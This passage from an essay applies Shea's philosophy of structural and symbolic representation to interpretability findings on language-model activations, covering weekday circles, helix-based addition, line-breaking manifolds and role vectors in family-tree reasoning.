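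The dispute affects Shea's answer to Camp. He denied that her list system was structural partly because each entry is like a little sentence. If the arrow in "L1→L2" is a separate symbol, like the words "leads to", the comparison holds. But if the system has no such symbol, and represents that the rat can get from one place to the other just by storing L1 and L2 as a pair, then a relation between vehicles represents a relation between places. The entry would then be a structural representation by Shea's own definition.

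## What does the account imply for the geometry of deep networks?

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. At any moment each unit has a numerical value, its activation, so the state of a layer with 4,096 units is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat each possible list as a point in an *activation space* and often find that inputs with similar meanings produce nearby points. Shea's account offers a way to ask whether the network's computations depend on that nearness.

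In the 2023 paper, Shea says that patterns of activation are typically organized, and that later layers process them in ways that depend on how similar they are to each other. He contrasts them with *symbols*, in a sense he takes from the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. All that matters about a symbol is whether another vehicle is of the same type. "Pam" looks more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but that doesn't affect who the names refer to or how anyone reasons with them.

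Patterns of activation can be symbols too. Shea gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. A plot of one layer's activations shows the pictures in clusters. If the later layers respond only to which cluster a point is in, the cluster as a whole would work like a name. Two pictures of shirts could produce quite different points in the shirt cluster, but the difference would not affect anything downstream.

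Shea also describes hypothetical mixed cases. Each cluster might stand for a category, while a point's position within the cluster represents the individual's size. Or each cluster might stand for a particular individual, with the clusters lined up from the least dominant individual to the most. Two points then stand for the same individual only if they are in the same cluster, but position along the line represents dominance. In both cases, the extra dimension has meaning only if later processing relies on it.

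### Content-specific computation

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step *content-specific* if it is a good one only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. The step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is good because dogs bark, which is no help in deciding what to infer about parrots. By contrast, the step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is good because of a general rule, which works just as well for robins.

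Shea argues that the steps a network learns between layers are often content-specific. A classifier must learn to label one region of inputs "train" and another "cherry", and how it should treat trains reveals almost nothing about how it should treat cherries. He cites a study of an image classifier by Güçlü and van Gerven, whose results suggest that different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes with no common rule. He calls the matter an empirical question and allows for exceptions in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, where some components seem to do fairly general jobs such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

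This can be reconciled with his later claim that activation patterns are usually organized if the two claims apply at different scales. An organized family is useful largely because one rule covers its whole range, and that range could be a single cluster. The output that the train cluster should produce has no bearing on what the cherry cluster should produce, but within the train cluster a single rule might still map larger trains to larger size estimates.

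Some computational steps are general across a whole family of representations. The three-neuron addition circuit handles three plus five in the same way as four plus six, so it does not seem to be content-specific by Shea's definition, although he does not discuss it in those terms. A network could contain both general and content-specific steps, and finding an organized family in one layer does not show which kind comes next.

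### From a plot to a test

A plot of clusters shows where the points are but not what later layers do with them. The clothing plot could look the same whether or not position within a cluster mattered to those layers. A similarity score has the same limitation.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found, for example, that the language model GPT-2's activations for the days of the week lie in a circle, in calendar order. The circle may do something else in GPT-2, but it does not enable the model to count days. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and guessing a day at random would get about 7 right.

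Shea does not lay out an experimental procedure, but his definitions suggest one: change an activation and see what changes downstream.

| Change to the activations | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point around within its cluster | Nothing changes until the point nears another cluster | Symbol |
| Move a point along a dimension | Later processing changes in step with what the dimension tracks | Organization |
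| Alter the relation between two active vectors, leaving what each stands for alone | The network responds as if the relation between the two things had changed | Structural representation |

A *vector* here is a pattern of activation treated as a list of numbers. An intervention can push a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the network's behavior there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. One pattern can also pass more than one test, as Shea's mixed cases would.

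### Seven days in a circle

Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, did better on the weekday questions, with 31 and 29 correct answers out of 49. Engels and colleagues found the circle in each model's activations for the day in the question. They then replaced the point for that day with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. They also tested points across the circle's plane in Mistral and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

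So these models read the day from the circle, but the swap would also work if the later layers had a separate response for each of the seven points, like a look-up table. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of something more continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, directly tested the spaces between the days of the week. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended with the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

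The time of day shifted the points around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the circle in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model's predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the activation the same distance in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

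This looks like Shea's first mixed case. The day represented depends on the cluster, and small movements around the circle within a cluster make little difference, as with a symbol. The time of day depends on a separate dimension that the model does use.

The seven days could still be more than symbols, because a family can be organized even if its members are discrete, as bee dances are. The order of the days would matter if a later step used it, for example by rotating any day's point two-sevenths of the way around the circle to find the day two days later. Neither study shows that the models do this, and Gupta and colleagues cite other work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not compute with it.

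### Adding on a clock

The way some language models add provides better evidence of organization. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent correctly, respectively.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a generalized helix describes the models' activations for numbers well. Each number has a position along a line and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 27 is therefore close to 28 on the line and shares a position with 37 on the circle that repeats every 10. That circle works like a clock face for the last digit. Adding 27 and 35 turns the hand seven-tenths of the way around from 0 and then another five-tenths, to 2, the last digit of 62.

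To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activation for that number with the helix formula's position for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by up to 7.21 points on average. Copying in the entire real activation for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial formula with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect.

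The last result matters most for Shea's distinction. At least for addition, a systematic rule for the whole family, a short formula based on numerical order, captures what the model uses. There would be no reason for such a formula to work if the model had an unrelated vehicle for each number. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did less well than a general statistical summary of the activations, so the models may use further structure for those operations.

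In GPT-J, middle layers appear to build a new helix position for the sum, which later layers convert into an answer. This resembles Shea's addition circuit, with a separate vehicle for the total. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two positions. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

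They also suggest why a model might not simply add positions on a line. Preliminary tests indicated that noise would have made GPT-J much less accurate if it had added that way. Shea counts tolerance of noise among the merits of organized families, but it helps less when the answer must be exact, because even a near miss, such as 61 for 27 plus 35, is wrong. Circles that separate neighboring numbers more widely are better suited to exact sums.

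### Attention and the end of a line

Neither the weekday circle nor the number helix is a clear case of a relation between two vectors having its own content. Mallory thinks Transformers are well equipped for such cases because of *attention*. An attention head transforms the vectors for two pieces of text and computes the dot product of the transformed vectors, which is larger the more closely they point in the same direction. That number determines how much information passes from one piece of text to the other. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress earlier inputs into a single vector and have no such operation for comparing them. He proposes that a single Transformer contains nominal, analogue and structural representations.

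*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) describes a mechanism of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The paper examines how the model breaks lines in text with a fixed width. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, "tin" will fit but "aluminum" will not. The model receives no character counts, so it has to compute them.

The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the position for 42 characters with the positions for other counts, the model changed whether it broke the line. Removing the six dimensions seriously harmed the model's performance only where a line break came next. The representations of the counts therefore form an organized family that the model uses.

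The model also has a curve for the width of the line, and certain attention heads compare the count with the width. In the ordinary activation space, the vectors for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means the same direction). After one of these heads transforms the vectors, their similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the edge is near. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

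A researcher who measured similarity only in the ordinary space would have missed most of this relation. The important relation is the one that holds after the network applies a transformation, and different heads apply different transformations.

Mallory is right that attention makes such relations usable, but that does not settle whether this one is a structural representation. The alignment affects what happens next, as Shea requires, and one could say it represents the nearness of the edge. But the heads' combined output is a further vector that stands for the number of characters remaining. This case is like the greenhouse vent. Since the model has a separate vehicle for the result, it seems simpler to say that the model subtracts one organized quantity from another.

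A later experiment on the same task also shows that a model can have a better geometric fit and still perform worse. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares one version of a model trained to arrange its character counts in an idealized helix with another trained on line breaking itself. The first had the better geometric fit over the full range of counts, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. But its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on the task.

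### Family trees inside a model

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) report a stronger candidate for structural representation. They gave 11 models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) generally answered well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

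Qin and colleagues then replaced Beth's activation in the story about Alice with the activation for "Eve" from a different prompt, a story about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the activation had carried over Eve's name but not her place in the other family.

They found that the activation for a person is roughly the sum of one vector for the name and another for the role. Subtracting a name's activation in one role from its activation in another gave a "role-swap" vector. When they added this vector to one person's activation in a new story and subtracted it from another's, the models answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

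Another experiment tested whether the models place everyone in a single coordinate system. Changing the first statement to "Alice has mother Beth" makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. Qin and colleagues copied the activations for the second statement, including Carol's, from the changed version into the original. If Carol's activation encoded her position relative to Alice, the models should have called her Alice's sister. They generally answered according to the original story, which suggests that they store each link separately and join the links when a question requires it. There were exceptions, most clearly with family trees.

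Despite the title, this is less like a paper map than like Camp's list system for rats, and the same doubt arises about whether it is structural. A separate pattern might stand for "has daughter", or a relation between the two role vectors might do so, which would make it a structural representation by Shea's definition. The experiments separate names from roles, but they don't show which of these is right. To find out, someone would have to change the relation between two role vectors while keeping both roles recognizable.

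Joining a name to a role raises the same issue as predication. The patterns for the name and the role occur together in one activation, and their co-occurrence represents that the person has that role. Heemskerk and Piccinini would presumably call that structural, and Shea would not.

### Does this change the picture from 2021?

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce more general steps than the basic picture of train and cherry clusters suggests. The heads that detect the end of a line work for any line width, and the relational reasoning carries over to names the models have never seen. The second result is especially close to what Shea meant by computation that is not content-specific, because the inference still works when the names are replaced. In 2021 his main examples of such computation involved networks with an added memory store, but he also said that networks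 could learn it and that Transformers might contain some. The results support these exceptions and are consistent with his view.

The studies of addition and line breaking do not show that general steps are typical. Both tasks have a simple rule to find, and researchers chose them partly for that reason. Even for arithmetic, Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival study that attributes the models' answers to a collection of heuristics in particular neurons. A general step can also have a narrow domain. Mistral and Llama answered many of the weekday questions correctly but failed at the equivalent sums when Engels and colleagues wrote them as modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

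### A match with the world or with words?

Showing that a model uses a geometric relation leaves open what the relation represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural match between a model's states and the world gives those states content only if the model exploits the match. The model does so only if its processing is sensitive to the internal relation and the match helps explain the model's success.

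The second requirement is hard to check because language reflects the world. A model's activations for color words may match the similarities between colors only because writers use the words for similar colors in similar ways. The match with word use could then explain the model's success, and the match with colors would be a side effect.

Williams proposes to tell the two apart by adjusting the geometry. Writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could therefore move the activations closer either to the true pattern of capitals or to the pattern of word use, and see which change improves performance more. What counts as an improvement depends on the model's training. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives the most likely next word. Williams thinks that getting the facts right becomes part of a model's task if human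 raters have also rewarded it for truthful and helpful answers.

Shea discusses one experiment that comes close. Chen and colleagues found directions in two models' activations that tracked the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing the activations away from a city's true position made the models worse at naming its country. But Chen and colleagues scored the models on geographical accuracy, although both had learned only to predict text. They also did not try the rival adjustment toward patterns of word use.

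Line breaking largely avoids this problem because the length of a line is a property of the text itself. Gurnee and colleagues can say that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts without first showing that the model represents anything beyond text. The same inference about cities or colors would require the comparison Williams describes.
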